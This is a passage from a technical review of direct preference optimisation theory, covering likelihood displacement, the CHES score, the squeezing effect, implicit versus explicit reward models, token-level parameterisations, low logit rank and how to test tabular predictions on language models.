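Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found it in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one comparison, where neither limited capacity nor conflicting examples could be the cause. They also found it without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

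### Why "No over Never" can favour "Yes"

A language model computes the logit of a token *z* as $W_z\cdot h$. The hidden embedding *h* is a vector that the network produces from the text so far, and the unembedding $W_z$ is a fixed-length vector that belongs to the token. Razin and colleagues analyse training in which both kinds of vector are free parameters. The kernel for one prompt is then

$$K(z,y)=W_z\cdot W_y+\|h\|^2\,\mathbf 1[z=y]$$

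The first term couples tokens with similar unembeddings. The second is the kernel of a tabular softmax, scaled by the squared length of *h*. Putting the full kernel into the first-order formula yields the paper's theorem for single tokens. The update pushes the preferred token down more strongly when $W_{y_w}\cdot W_{y_l}$ is larger and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Among the tokens not compared, those whose unembeddings align best with that difference gain the most.

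In a small example, the unembeddings lie on a single axis from denial to assent, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. *h* starts at 0, so all three tokens are equally likely. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves *h* in the positive direction, towards "Yes". Adding 2 to all three unembeddings changes no probability and gives 0, 1 and 3. These are the numbers of qualifications in the previous example, so the same step lowers "No" from 0.333 to 0.281 and raises "Yes" to 0.511.

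In real models, where unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, Razin and colleagues often found that a large part of $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' unembeddings, is orthogonal to the preferred token's unembedding. A training step can then raise the probability of tokens barely related to the preferred one.

### The CHES score

In longer responses, the model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so the hidden embeddings of the two responses matter as well. The theorem for this case contains an inner product for every pair of positions, with a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive in practice and set them all to 1. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and the rejected response, this gives the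 *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. With $S_w=(3,1)$, a rejected response with $S_l=(4,1)$ has a score of 3, and one with $S_l=(1,3)$ has a score of −4.

The derivation lets the hidden embedding of each partial text move freely. This applies the tabular assumption to the embeddings, and it leaves out every effect that passes through the shared weights below them. The derivation therefore doesn't establish whether the score works for real networks. To test this, Razin and colleagues sorted the comparisons in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 around each of five percentiles from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each subset. For OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, a higher percentile always meant a larger fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. On the lowest-scoring subsets,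 that log-probability rose. Neither the edit distance between the two texts nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

Response length may explain part of this success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive for Llama-3-8B on these data, so a pair with a long rejected response and a short preferred one tends to have a high score. To filter data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that divides each term by the lengths of the responses in it.

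### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement may do little harm in ordinary chat, where many responses are acceptable, but it can do more in safety training. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. They labelled refusals as better than harmful answers and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, solely to increase refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

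Both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so most of the training resembled teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never". The pairs with the highest length-normalised CHES scores tended to contain two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either type alone also reduced refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rates further. Filtering still worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again. The filter mostly discards pairs whose two responses are of the same type, so keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer might achieve much of the same benefit without embeddings.

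### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland locate the cause of falling probabilities in the half of the DPO update that pushes the rejected response down. Take that half alone, for one prompt with free logits. A step of size *s* that lowers $\log\pi(y_l)$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta f(y_l)=-s\,\big(1-\pi(y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta f(z)=s\,\pi(z)\ \text{ for every other } z$$

The other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely response gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. Here is a step with *s* = 1, first with only the downward half and then with the upward half added:

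| Response | Before | Rejected response pushed down | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.398 |
| Preferred | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.540 |
| Another | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The rejected response starts with a probability below 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.08 that the most likely response gains comes from the other two. This effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. If it had started at 0.5, with the others at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, all three would have gained probability.

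The last column shows the weakness of this explanation. The upward half subtracts *s*π(*z*) from every logit, so the two sets of proportional terms cancel and leave the ordinary tabular step. Razin and colleagues make this objection and prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyse, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred response never loses probability. The kernel gives the same result because, with *h* fixed, only the term $\|h\|^2\,\mathbf 1[z=y]$ remains, which makes the update tabular.

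With longer responses, the cancellation is incomplete. After the first token on which the two responses differ, the model predicts the next tokens from two different texts, so the two sets of probabilities no longer match, and the kernel weights them differently. Squeezing can then contribute to displacement alongside the similarities that CHES measures. Ren and Sutherland see the two accounts as compatible and leave reconciling them more fully to later work.

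They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. All the kinds they tracked became less likely. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, so the next-token distributions became much more peaked, as squeezing would make them. The recorded tokens need not form a text that the model would write, so this result doesn't identify a complete response that gained what the others lost.

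A possible but counterintuitive remedy for squeezing is to train on the rejected responses too before DPO, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, a model trained this way won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The most likely tokens also gained probability more slowly than in ordinary DPO, as the squeezing explanation predicts.

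The model itself generated the rejected responses in the refusal experiments, so they were probably not especially unlikely, but displacement still occurred. Generating the data with the model therefore does not fully prevent displacement.

### Later work on displacement

Papers from 2025 and 2026 develop both explanations. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The factor *g* should make such updates negligible once the margin is large, but the paper finds that it often shrinks them too little. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's current responses, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before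 an update. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) supports the similarity account and links displacement to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous.

The problem persists. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes asymmetric constraints against displacement in vision-language models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a decline in the probabilities of both responses from squeezing and from "valley collapse", in which responses that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

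A guarantee about margins does not rule out displacement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures success by how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and notes that both probabilities may fall even when this happens. A model could therefore score perfectly on this measure and still show displacement on every prompt.

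### Carrying a preference over to new prompts

Because of the same coupling, training on a preference for one prompt also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts. Suppose the one-weight policy can give two answers to a question about the freezing point of seawater, "At −2 °C." and "At −2 °C at normal salinity." The training step on the boiling-water prompt raises the probability of the second answer from 0.50 to 0.57.

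*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the kernel to study over-refusal, an unwelcome case of such transfer in which a model also rejects harmless requests. Its analysis covers only the first token of a response, because the effects on whole sequences are much harder to compute.

How far a preference carries depends on what the prompts and responses have in common. Consider single-token responses again, with fixed hidden embeddings and trainable unembeddings. For a token *z* after prompt *x′* and a token *y* after prompt *x*, the kernel is

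$$K=h_{x'}\cdot h_x\ \text{ if } z=y,\qquad K=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

This policy generalises across similar prompts but is still tabular across tokens. Raising the logit of "Yes" after one prompt also raises it after similar prompts, but does not change the logit of "Sure".

Im and Li (2025) prove that DPO can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same. Under similar conditions, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO cannot generalise to new tokens. Two tokens that never occur in the training data have equal implicit rewards throughout training, so the policy ranks them no better than chance.

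### Why an explicit reward model copes better with new wordings

In two-stage RLHF, the usual reward model starts from the same kind of network but computes the reward as $u\cdot h_{x,y}$, where *u* is a trainable vector and $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt and the complete response. With fixed hidden embeddings, a training step changes the reward of a response in proportion to

$$h_{x',z}\cdot\big(h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big)$$

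The individual tokens no longer appear. If the network gives "Yes" and "Sure" similar hidden embeddings, raising the reward for one also raises the reward for the other.

For longer responses, each pair of positions contributes to the change in implicit reward an inner product of hidden embeddings times a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same, and tends to be negative if they differ but each is plausible in the other's place. Suppose that at each of two positions the model predicts "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.4 and "No" with 0.1. When training raises "Yes" at one position, the coefficient is 0.42 for "Yes" at the other position and −0.48 for "Sure". When the coefficient is negative, a more similar context lowers the implicit reward more because it makes the inner product larger. Training can therefore lower the implicit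 reward of a good paraphrase of the preferred response because the two are close in meaning.

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement and four that express disagreement, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. They trained all the weights, so the hidden embeddings could change. On new prompts with the original responses, both kinds ranked every pair correctly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly and almost always preferred disagreement.

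The gap was smaller on ordinary data. The following accuracies are averages over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out data of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out data of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
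| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording explains the rows where the explicit models do better, but not why implicit models trained on chat were ten points better at mathematics and code, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues instead that implicit models are weak because DPO has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues dispute that this explains ranking accuracy. An implicit reward can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a margin δ while the total probability of the correct ones grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For δ = β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, which makes little difference if the model almost never produces a correct answer. In their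 experiment, Pythia-1B learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. As an implicit reward model it reached 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but it generated no correct cycles.

These differences matter for the results that equate DPO with two-stage RLHF, which require both methods to express the same rewards. An implicit and an explicit model built from the same network can fit the training comparisons equally well and still rank new responses differently. Razin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason DPO often does worse than RLHF. Their experiments measured how well the models ranked given responses, but did not compare the policies each method would produce.

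## Whole-response logits and token-by-token generation

Most of the theory gives every complete response a logit of its own, but a language model has no such logit. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns these logits into probabilities and samples one token. The probability of a response is the product

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the response before token $t$. The logarithm of this product can serve as a whole-response logit in a formula, but training can change it only through the factors. This would be true even of a model with unlimited parameters.

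### A table with one logit per prefix and token

To separate the effect of generating by token from the effect of sharing weights, one can give each prompt, prefix and next token its own free logit:

$$\pi_\theta(v\mid x,p)=\frac{\exp(\theta_{x,p,v})}{\sum_{v'}\exp(\theta_{x,p,v'})}$$

If responses have a maximum length, this token-level table can represent every distribution that gives all of them a positive probability. For a target distribution $P$, set the probability of token $v$ after prefix $p$ to the share of responses beginning with $p$ that continue with $v$:

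$$\pi(v\mid p)=\frac{P(\text{response begins with }pv)}{P(\text{response begins with }p)}$$

In the product over positions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves $P(y)$. With a vocabulary of two tokens and responses of length three, the whole-response table has eight logits and seven degrees of freedom. The token-level table has two logits for each of seven prefixes, and also has seven degrees of freedom.

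Theorems about where the optimum lies therefore hold for both tables. The DPO loss is no longer convex in the token logits, but any point where its gradient vanishes is still a global minimum, because the conversion between the two sets of logits is smooth in both directions once the free constants are fixed.

The two parameterisations have different gradients. With token-by-token generation, the derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to $\theta_{p,v}$ is $\mathbf 1[v=y_t]-\pi(v\mid p)$ if $p$ is the prefix of *y* before token $t$, and zero otherwise. Two responses that begin with the same tokens therefore share parameters, even in a tabular model.

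### One comparison in both tables

Suppose that each answer about boiling water consists of three tokens. The first is "At" or "About", the second is "100 °C" or "90 °C", and the third is a full stop or "at sea level." All eight possible answers start with probability 0.125. People prefer "At 100 °C at sea level." to "At 90 °C."

One DPO step moves the parameters by $s$ times the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. The position of each logit determines what happens to it:

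- Before the first piece, both answers have the same prefix and continue with "At", so their gradients cancel.
- After "At", the answers part. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves $+s$ for "100 °C" and $-s$ for "90 °C".
- After "At 100 °C", only the preferred answer contributes. Its last piece gains $s(1-0.5)$ and the alternative loses $0.5s$.
- After "At 90 °C", only the rejected answer contributes, with the opposite signs.

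With $s=0.3$, the new probabilities are:

| Answer | Whole-response table | Token-level table |
|---|---|---|
| "At 100 °C at sea level." (preferred) | 0.167 | 0.185 |
| "At 90 °C." (rejected) | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| "At 100 °C." | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| "At 90 °C at sea level." | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Each of the four beginning with "About" | 0.124 | 0.125 |

The preferred response cannot lose probability in such a step, whatever the size of the step or the length of the responses. Its token probabilities before the split stay the same. At the split and at each later position, its own token is the only one whose logit rises. Token-by-token generation is therefore not enough to explain likelihood displacement after training on a single comparison.

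The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe occurs in this table, but only after prefixes that appear in the rejected response and not the preferred one. To lower the preferred response's probability, the effect would have to spread to other prefixes through shared weights.

The token-level table also generalises a little. The response "At 100 °C." gains probability because it begins like the preferred answer, even though nobody judged it. The response "About 100 °C at sea level." means almost the same thing but gains no probability.

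The same step size has different effects in the two tables. It increases the log-ratio between the two compared answers by 0.6 in the whole-response table and by 0.9 in the token-level table, because each position after the split adds to the increase. For two twenty-token responses that differ from the first token onwards, with a large vocabulary and uniform probabilities, a small step changes the log-ratio about 20 times as much in the token-level table as in the whole-response table. The quadratic convergence proof depends on exactly how much the log-ratio changes, so it does not cover the token-level table.

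### The optimum one token at a time

The KL-penalised optimum also has a token-by-token form. Rafailov and colleagues described it in 2024, and Shi and colleagues restate it in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*:

$$\pi^*(v\mid p)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid p)\exp\big(q^*(v\mid p)/\beta\big)$$

$$q^*(v\mid p)=\begin{cases}r^*(pv)&\text{if }v\text{ ends the response}\\[2pt]\beta\log\sum_{u}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u\mid pv)\exp\big(q^*(u\mid pv)/\beta\big)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

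Here $r^*(pv)$ is the reward of the complete response. Unrolling the recursion shows that $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ is the average of $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference policy might finish the text. So $q^*$ lies between the average and the highest reward of the resulting responses, approaching the average for large $\beta$ and the highest for small $\beta$.

In their proof, Shi and colleagues keep a running total that starts at $\beta\log Z$ and adds β times the log-ratio of π\* to the reference policy at each token. By the closed form for whole responses, this total equals the reward at the last token. It also satisfies the recursion, because the next-token probabilities must sum to 1 after every prefix. The total therefore equals $q^*$ at each token, and β times the log-ratio at any token after the first is the change in $q^*$ from the previous token.

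Take the original three responses again, with rewards of 1 for *a* ("At 100 °C."), 2 for *b* (the detailed answer) and 0 for *c* ("At 90 °C."), a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The reference policy begins with "At 100 °C" two thirds of the time and then chooses evenly between the endings of *a* and *b*. Hence

$$q^*(\text{"At 100 °C"})=\log\big(\tfrac12e^1+\tfrac12e^2\big)\approx1.62$$

and $q^*$ is 0 for "At 90 °C". The optimal policy begins with "At 100 °C" with probability 0.910 and then chooses the ending of *b* with probability 0.731. The product is 0.665, as in the whole-response formula. The implicit reward of *b*, 0.69, splits into 0.31 for the opening and 0.38 for the ending.

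### Does the policy have a harder target than the reward model?

Shi and colleagues use this recursion to argue that it does. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but the policy has to reflect $q^*$ at every prefix, and $q^*$ depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. If the reference policy in the example followed "At 100 °C" with the ending of *b* only 1% of the time, $q^*$ for that opening would fall from 1.62 to 1.02 with the same rewards.

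They conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, and that this helps explain why small reward models often work acceptably. In 2022, for example, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. This practice is weak evidence for the argument, because the policy also has to write fluent text.

In the two-token construction of Shi and colleagues, the policy has a harder target than the reward model because its weights for the first token must account for the second. They also write that the policy *always* faces the more complex target, but the recursion does not establish this. Suppose that people care only whether a response refuses a request, and that the first token settles this. After that token, $q^*$ is the same for every continuation, so the optimal policy differs from the reference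 policy only in the probabilities of the first token. A reward model can be equally simple here. The policy also starts from the reference model's weights, so it has to learn only a change to the distribution. How hard that change is to learn depends on how far ahead the probabilities of early tokens must account for the reward. This does not affect what a token-level table can represent, since it can store any $q^*$.

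### Turning a response-level sampler into a decoding rule

The same look-ahead causes a problem when theorists' samplers are put into practice. For language models, Shi and colleagues adapt their policy-guided mixture so that the two responses in each guided pair come from

$$\pi^{s1}\propto\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi^{s2}\propto\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

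Both formulas apply to probabilities of complete responses, whose normaliser nobody can compute. Shi and colleagues therefore use logit mixing, in which they add the two models' next-token logits after each prefix, with the same weights, and sample the next token from the softmax of the sum.

A small example shows that this is a different distribution. Suppose each response has two tokens, each either A or B. The policy and the reference policy both give A and B equal probability for the first token, and also for the second token if the first is A. If the first token is B, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

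| Response | Policy | Reference policy | Square root of the product | Equal mixture of whole responses | Token-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| BA | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The equal mixture of whole responses begins with B with probability 0.375, but token-level mixing begins with B half the time. For general weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correct rule for the next token is

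$$\pi(v\mid p)\propto\pi_1(v\mid p)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(v\mid p)^{w_2}\,M(pv)$$

where $M(pv)$ sums the same weighted product over all continuations of $pv$. It is 1 after A and 0.6 after B, since the policies disagree there. Token-level mixing leaves $M$ out.

With weights of 3/2 and −1/2, the error goes the other way. $M$ is then 2.73 after B, so the correct mixture begins with B 73% of the time, while token-level mixing still gives 50%. The two samplers in a guided pair should make different first choices here, but token-level mixing makes those choices identical. The error can grow with response length. If the policies disagreed as strongly at ten successive positions after B, an equal mixture of whole responses would begin with B only 0.6% of the time.

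### What the greedy-decoding argument establishes

To justify logit mixing, Shi and colleagues take logarithms. With $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ for the two models' next-token log-probabilities,

$$\arg\max_y\ \pi_1(y)^{w_1}\pi_2(y)^{w_2}=\arg\max_y\ \sum_t\big[w_1\zeta_1(y_t\mid y_{<t})+w_2\zeta_2(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The equation is correct. Searching all complete responses for the highest sum of mixed logits finds the mixture's most likely response. Greedy decoding instead picks the best token at each step, so the equation does not support Shi and colleagues' inference that greedy decoding from the mixture is equivalent to greedy decoding from the mixed logits.

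A slight change to the example makes the two differ. If both policies begin with A 45% of the time and with B 55% of the time, greedy decoding from the mixed logits starts with B. In the correct mixture, A has weight 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 and B has weight 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, so greedy decoding starts with A. The most likely complete responses also start with A.

Shi and colleagues generated training responses by random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so even a valid argument about greedy decoding would not describe their experiments. The experiments therefore test a token-level sampler inspired by the theorem. The practical version of Nash-MD has the same gap between theory and implementation.

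The equal mixture can be sampled exactly by adding a rejection step to token-level mixing. The sampler records the sum of the mixed next-token probabilities at each prefix, before normalisation, and keeps the finished response with a probability equal to the product of these sums. In the first example, this keeps every response that begins with A and 60% of those that begin with B, which restores the correct value of 0.375. On average, at least a fraction $e^{-\mathrm{KL}/2}$ of responses is kept, where KL is the divergence between the two policies. For a divergence of 2, that is 37%. The method does not work for weights of 3/2 and −1/2, because the sums are then at least 1 and have no upper limit.

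### How restricted next-token logits are

Part of the difference between a real model and the token-level table follows from the model's architecture. Each logit is the inner product of an unembedding and a hidden embedding, both vectors of $d$ numbers. A matrix of logits with one row per prefix therefore has a rank of at most $d$, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same $d$ rows. A model with 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens cannot produce most patterns of next-token logits. Yang and colleagues formalised this limit in 2017, and it became known as the softmax bottleneck.

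The bottleneck concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) ask whether something similar holds for longer continuations. Their *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history, such as a prompt, and a column for each pair of a future text and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history followed by the future text, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the matrix has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers per history are enough to determine these logits for every future text in the matrix.

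Up to normalising constants, the log-probability of a response is then the inner product of a prompt vector and a response vector. This is close to the log-linear policies of the theory, but with weights that depend on the prompt.

The softmax bottleneck does not imply such a structure. Suppose the next-token logits after every text are a multiple of one fixed vector, so their matrix has rank 1. The multiple can still be any number for each text. If we split each text into a history and a future, these numbers form an arbitrary matrix, whose rank can grow exponentially with the length of the texts.

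### Measurements on trained models

Golowich and colleagues measured the extended matrix for OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. For the main comparison, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. The singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes to the matrix, fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the value's position in the order from largest to smallest.

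When the exponent α is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, but below that threshold the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix's size. The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices from trained models. It was 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training.

An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 1/2. The bound on the relative error falls as rank to the power −0.036, so halving the bound requires a rank more than 200 million times as high. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows, so it is uncertain whether the exponent stays above 1/2 for all possible texts. Their second measure, the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of a low-rank approximation, relates more directly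 to the model's behaviour. It also fell roughly as a power of the rank, and did so similarly for matrices of different sizes.

Golowich and colleagues approximated the row of a target prompt by a weighted sum of the rows of other histories. They then generated 15 tokens from OLMo-1b by applying the same weights to the logits the model produced after those other histories. Finding the weights required querying the model on the target prompt. Over 250 continuations of 50 prompts, the method's next-token distributions were closer to the model's own than those of three baselines: the same method fitted only to the first next token, the model limited to its last five tokens of context, and an earlier training checkpoint. The method still beat the baselines when the other histories were random sequences of tokens. In a table, the logits for one prompt would provide no information about those for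 another.

These measurements describe the functions that trained models compute, not the limits of what their weights could represent, so they do not show that π\* lies outside the policy class. The untrained OLMo-1b had the same architecture but no clear low-rank structure, so the structure must come largely from training. However, if the reference policy and the trained policy both have low rank, the matrix of their token-level log-ratios has a rank of at most the sum of their ranks. The implicit reward would then have far fewer degrees of freedom than a table allows. The experiments followed models through pretraining but not preference training, so they do not show whether the rank stays low.

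Low rank suggests a policy class between the table and the log-linear policy. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model whose extended matrices have rank at most $d$ is equivalent to a simple recurrent model. The recurrent model keeps a state of $d$ numbers, samples the next token from a softmax of a linear function of the state, then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on that token and its position. With 50,257 tokens, responses of length twenty and $d=100$, it has about 10 billion parameters, compared with 10⁹⁴ for a table. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence and stresses that the logits of modern models have much more structure than their probabilities.

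Golowich and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close copy of such a model if it can query the logits after any text. Learning from sampled texts alone is computationally hard in the worst case, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Preference data consist of judgements on sampled texts, so the efficient-learning result does not transfer to DPO. The theorems also require exactly low rank, but the measured matrices have only approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues leave the extension to approximate rank open.

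## Testing a tabular prediction on a language model

Trained models have structure that a table lacks, and proofs alone rarely show whether a tabular prediction still holds for them. An experiment can show this if it measures the predicted quantity and drops the assumptions a few at a time. A good prediction to test is that DPO converges faster with the policy-guided mixture than with uniform sampling.

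### Four stages

| Stage | Assumption dropped | What to measure | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular simulation | None at first, then exact gradients | Largest error δ after each update | The mixture loses its advantage at a realistic noise level |
| Log-linear policy | Separate logits, then a realisable optimum | The same, at each sampler's best learning rate | Uniform sampling is just as fast once tuned |
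| Small transformer, all responses listed | Logits linear in the weights, a single prompt | δ for every pair, and the exact shortfall from π\* | The advantage disappears, or the samplers lead to different policies |
| Full language model | A response set that one can list and sample exactly | δ on a fixed set of pairs, at many points in training | The mixture needs as many updates to reach a given error |

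In the first stage, three successive errors are enough to estimate the order of convergence, which is about 1 for linear and 2 for quadratic convergence:

$$p\approx\frac{\log(e_{t+1}/e_t)}{\log(e_t/e_{t-1})}$$

The errors in the earlier boiling-water example give *p* ≈ 1.0 for uniform sampling and *p* ≈ 2.0 for the policy-guided mixture. If a simulation with exact gradients doesn't reproduce these values, that suggests a mistake in the code or the proof, and we learn nothing about language models from it. The simulation becomes informative when it estimates its gradients from as many judgements as one could collect in practice.

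The effect can disappear as early as the log-linear stage. In the earlier policy with overlapping features for *a* and *b*, each update near the optimum leaves 50% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error with the mixture and 56% with uniform sampling. Reducing that error a thousandfold takes about 10 updates with the mixture and 12 with uniform sampling, and raising the learning rate for uniform sampling by 13% removes the difference. With a tabular policy, no learning rate can remove it, because the two samplers have different orders of convergence. Testing both samplers on the log-linear policy at the same learning rate would therefore show an advantage for the mixture that comes from step size.

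A small transformer can have a response set short enough to list. With ten tokens and three positions there are 1,000 responses and 499,500 pairs, so a program can compute every probability, π\* and the error on every pair. Uniform sampling, which is impractical for real texts, is easy here. One can also train on several prompts and measure the effect on the others. Training well past the point where the loss flattens shows whether the two samplers end at the same policy. If they don't, either the network cannot represent π\* or training has stalled, and the comparison between samplers is no longer only about speed.

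The error δ can still be measured in a full language model, because computing it requires only the reward gap between two responses and their log-probabilities under two models. The reward gap is known if the preference labels are drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities from a reward model. An experiment can therefore fix a few thousand pairs in advance, record δ on them throughout training, and count the updates each sampler needs to reach a given error. The pairs should include responses that the samplers rarely produce.

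A benchmark score is no substitute for this measurement. AuxDPO, for example, improved language models without anyone showing that misspecification had been the problem.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

Shi and colleagues skipped the intermediate stages. After simulations that included a problem with 20 responses, they trained language models on prompts from two data sets, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt. These experiments differed from the simulations in several ways.

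The theorem assumes that unguided pairs are sampled uniformly, but uniformly drawn token sequences are gibberish, so the language model test samples these pairs from the model instead. Each pair's weight then includes the probabilities of its two responses. The theorem's weights cancel the slope of the sigmoid equally for all pairs, whereas the new weights are concentrated on responses that the model already favours.

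*The guided pairs changed as well.* In the theorem, the ratio of the current policy to the reference policy enters the guided distributions with the exponents β and −β. In the practical version the exponents are 1/2 and −1/2, multiplied by the current policy. The two agree on how a pair's weight should grow with its implicit reward gap only when β = 1/2. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 would multiply the guided weight by 74 relative to a gap of 0, where the theorem asks for 1.5. (Logit mixing, which replaces exact sampling from these distributions, adds an error of its own.)

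*The mixing ratio became a setting.* The theorem fixes the share of guided pairs through sums over all responses. Shi and colleagues approximate it from the largest reward *R*:

$$\text{share of guided pairs}=\frac{e^{R}+e^{-R}}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}$$

This gives 0.96 for *R* = 4 and 0.61 for *R* = 1. They instead used shares of 0.7 for *R* = 4 and 1 for *R* = 1, which reverses the formula's order. A share of 1 means that every pair is guided, but in their own 20-response simulation the guided component had no stable advantage when used alone. A largest reward of 4 is also outside the theorem's range of 0 to 1.

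Training ran for three rounds, and the sampler changed only between rounds, whereas in the theorem it changes after every gradient step. If training starts from the reference policy, the two policies in the guided formula are identical in the first round, so guided pairs have the same distribution as on-policy pairs. Any difference between the new method and on-policy DPO must then arise in the last two rounds.

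### What the win rates support

These are the final win rates on test prompts, averaged over three seeds:

| Data set | Vanilla DPO | On-policy DPO | New sampler | Gain over on-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 73.3% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 2.4 points |
| Iterative-Prompt | 79.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 0.9 points |

On Safe-RLHF the strongest competitor was another online method, Hybrid GSHF, at 78.7%, which reduces the gain to 2.0 points.

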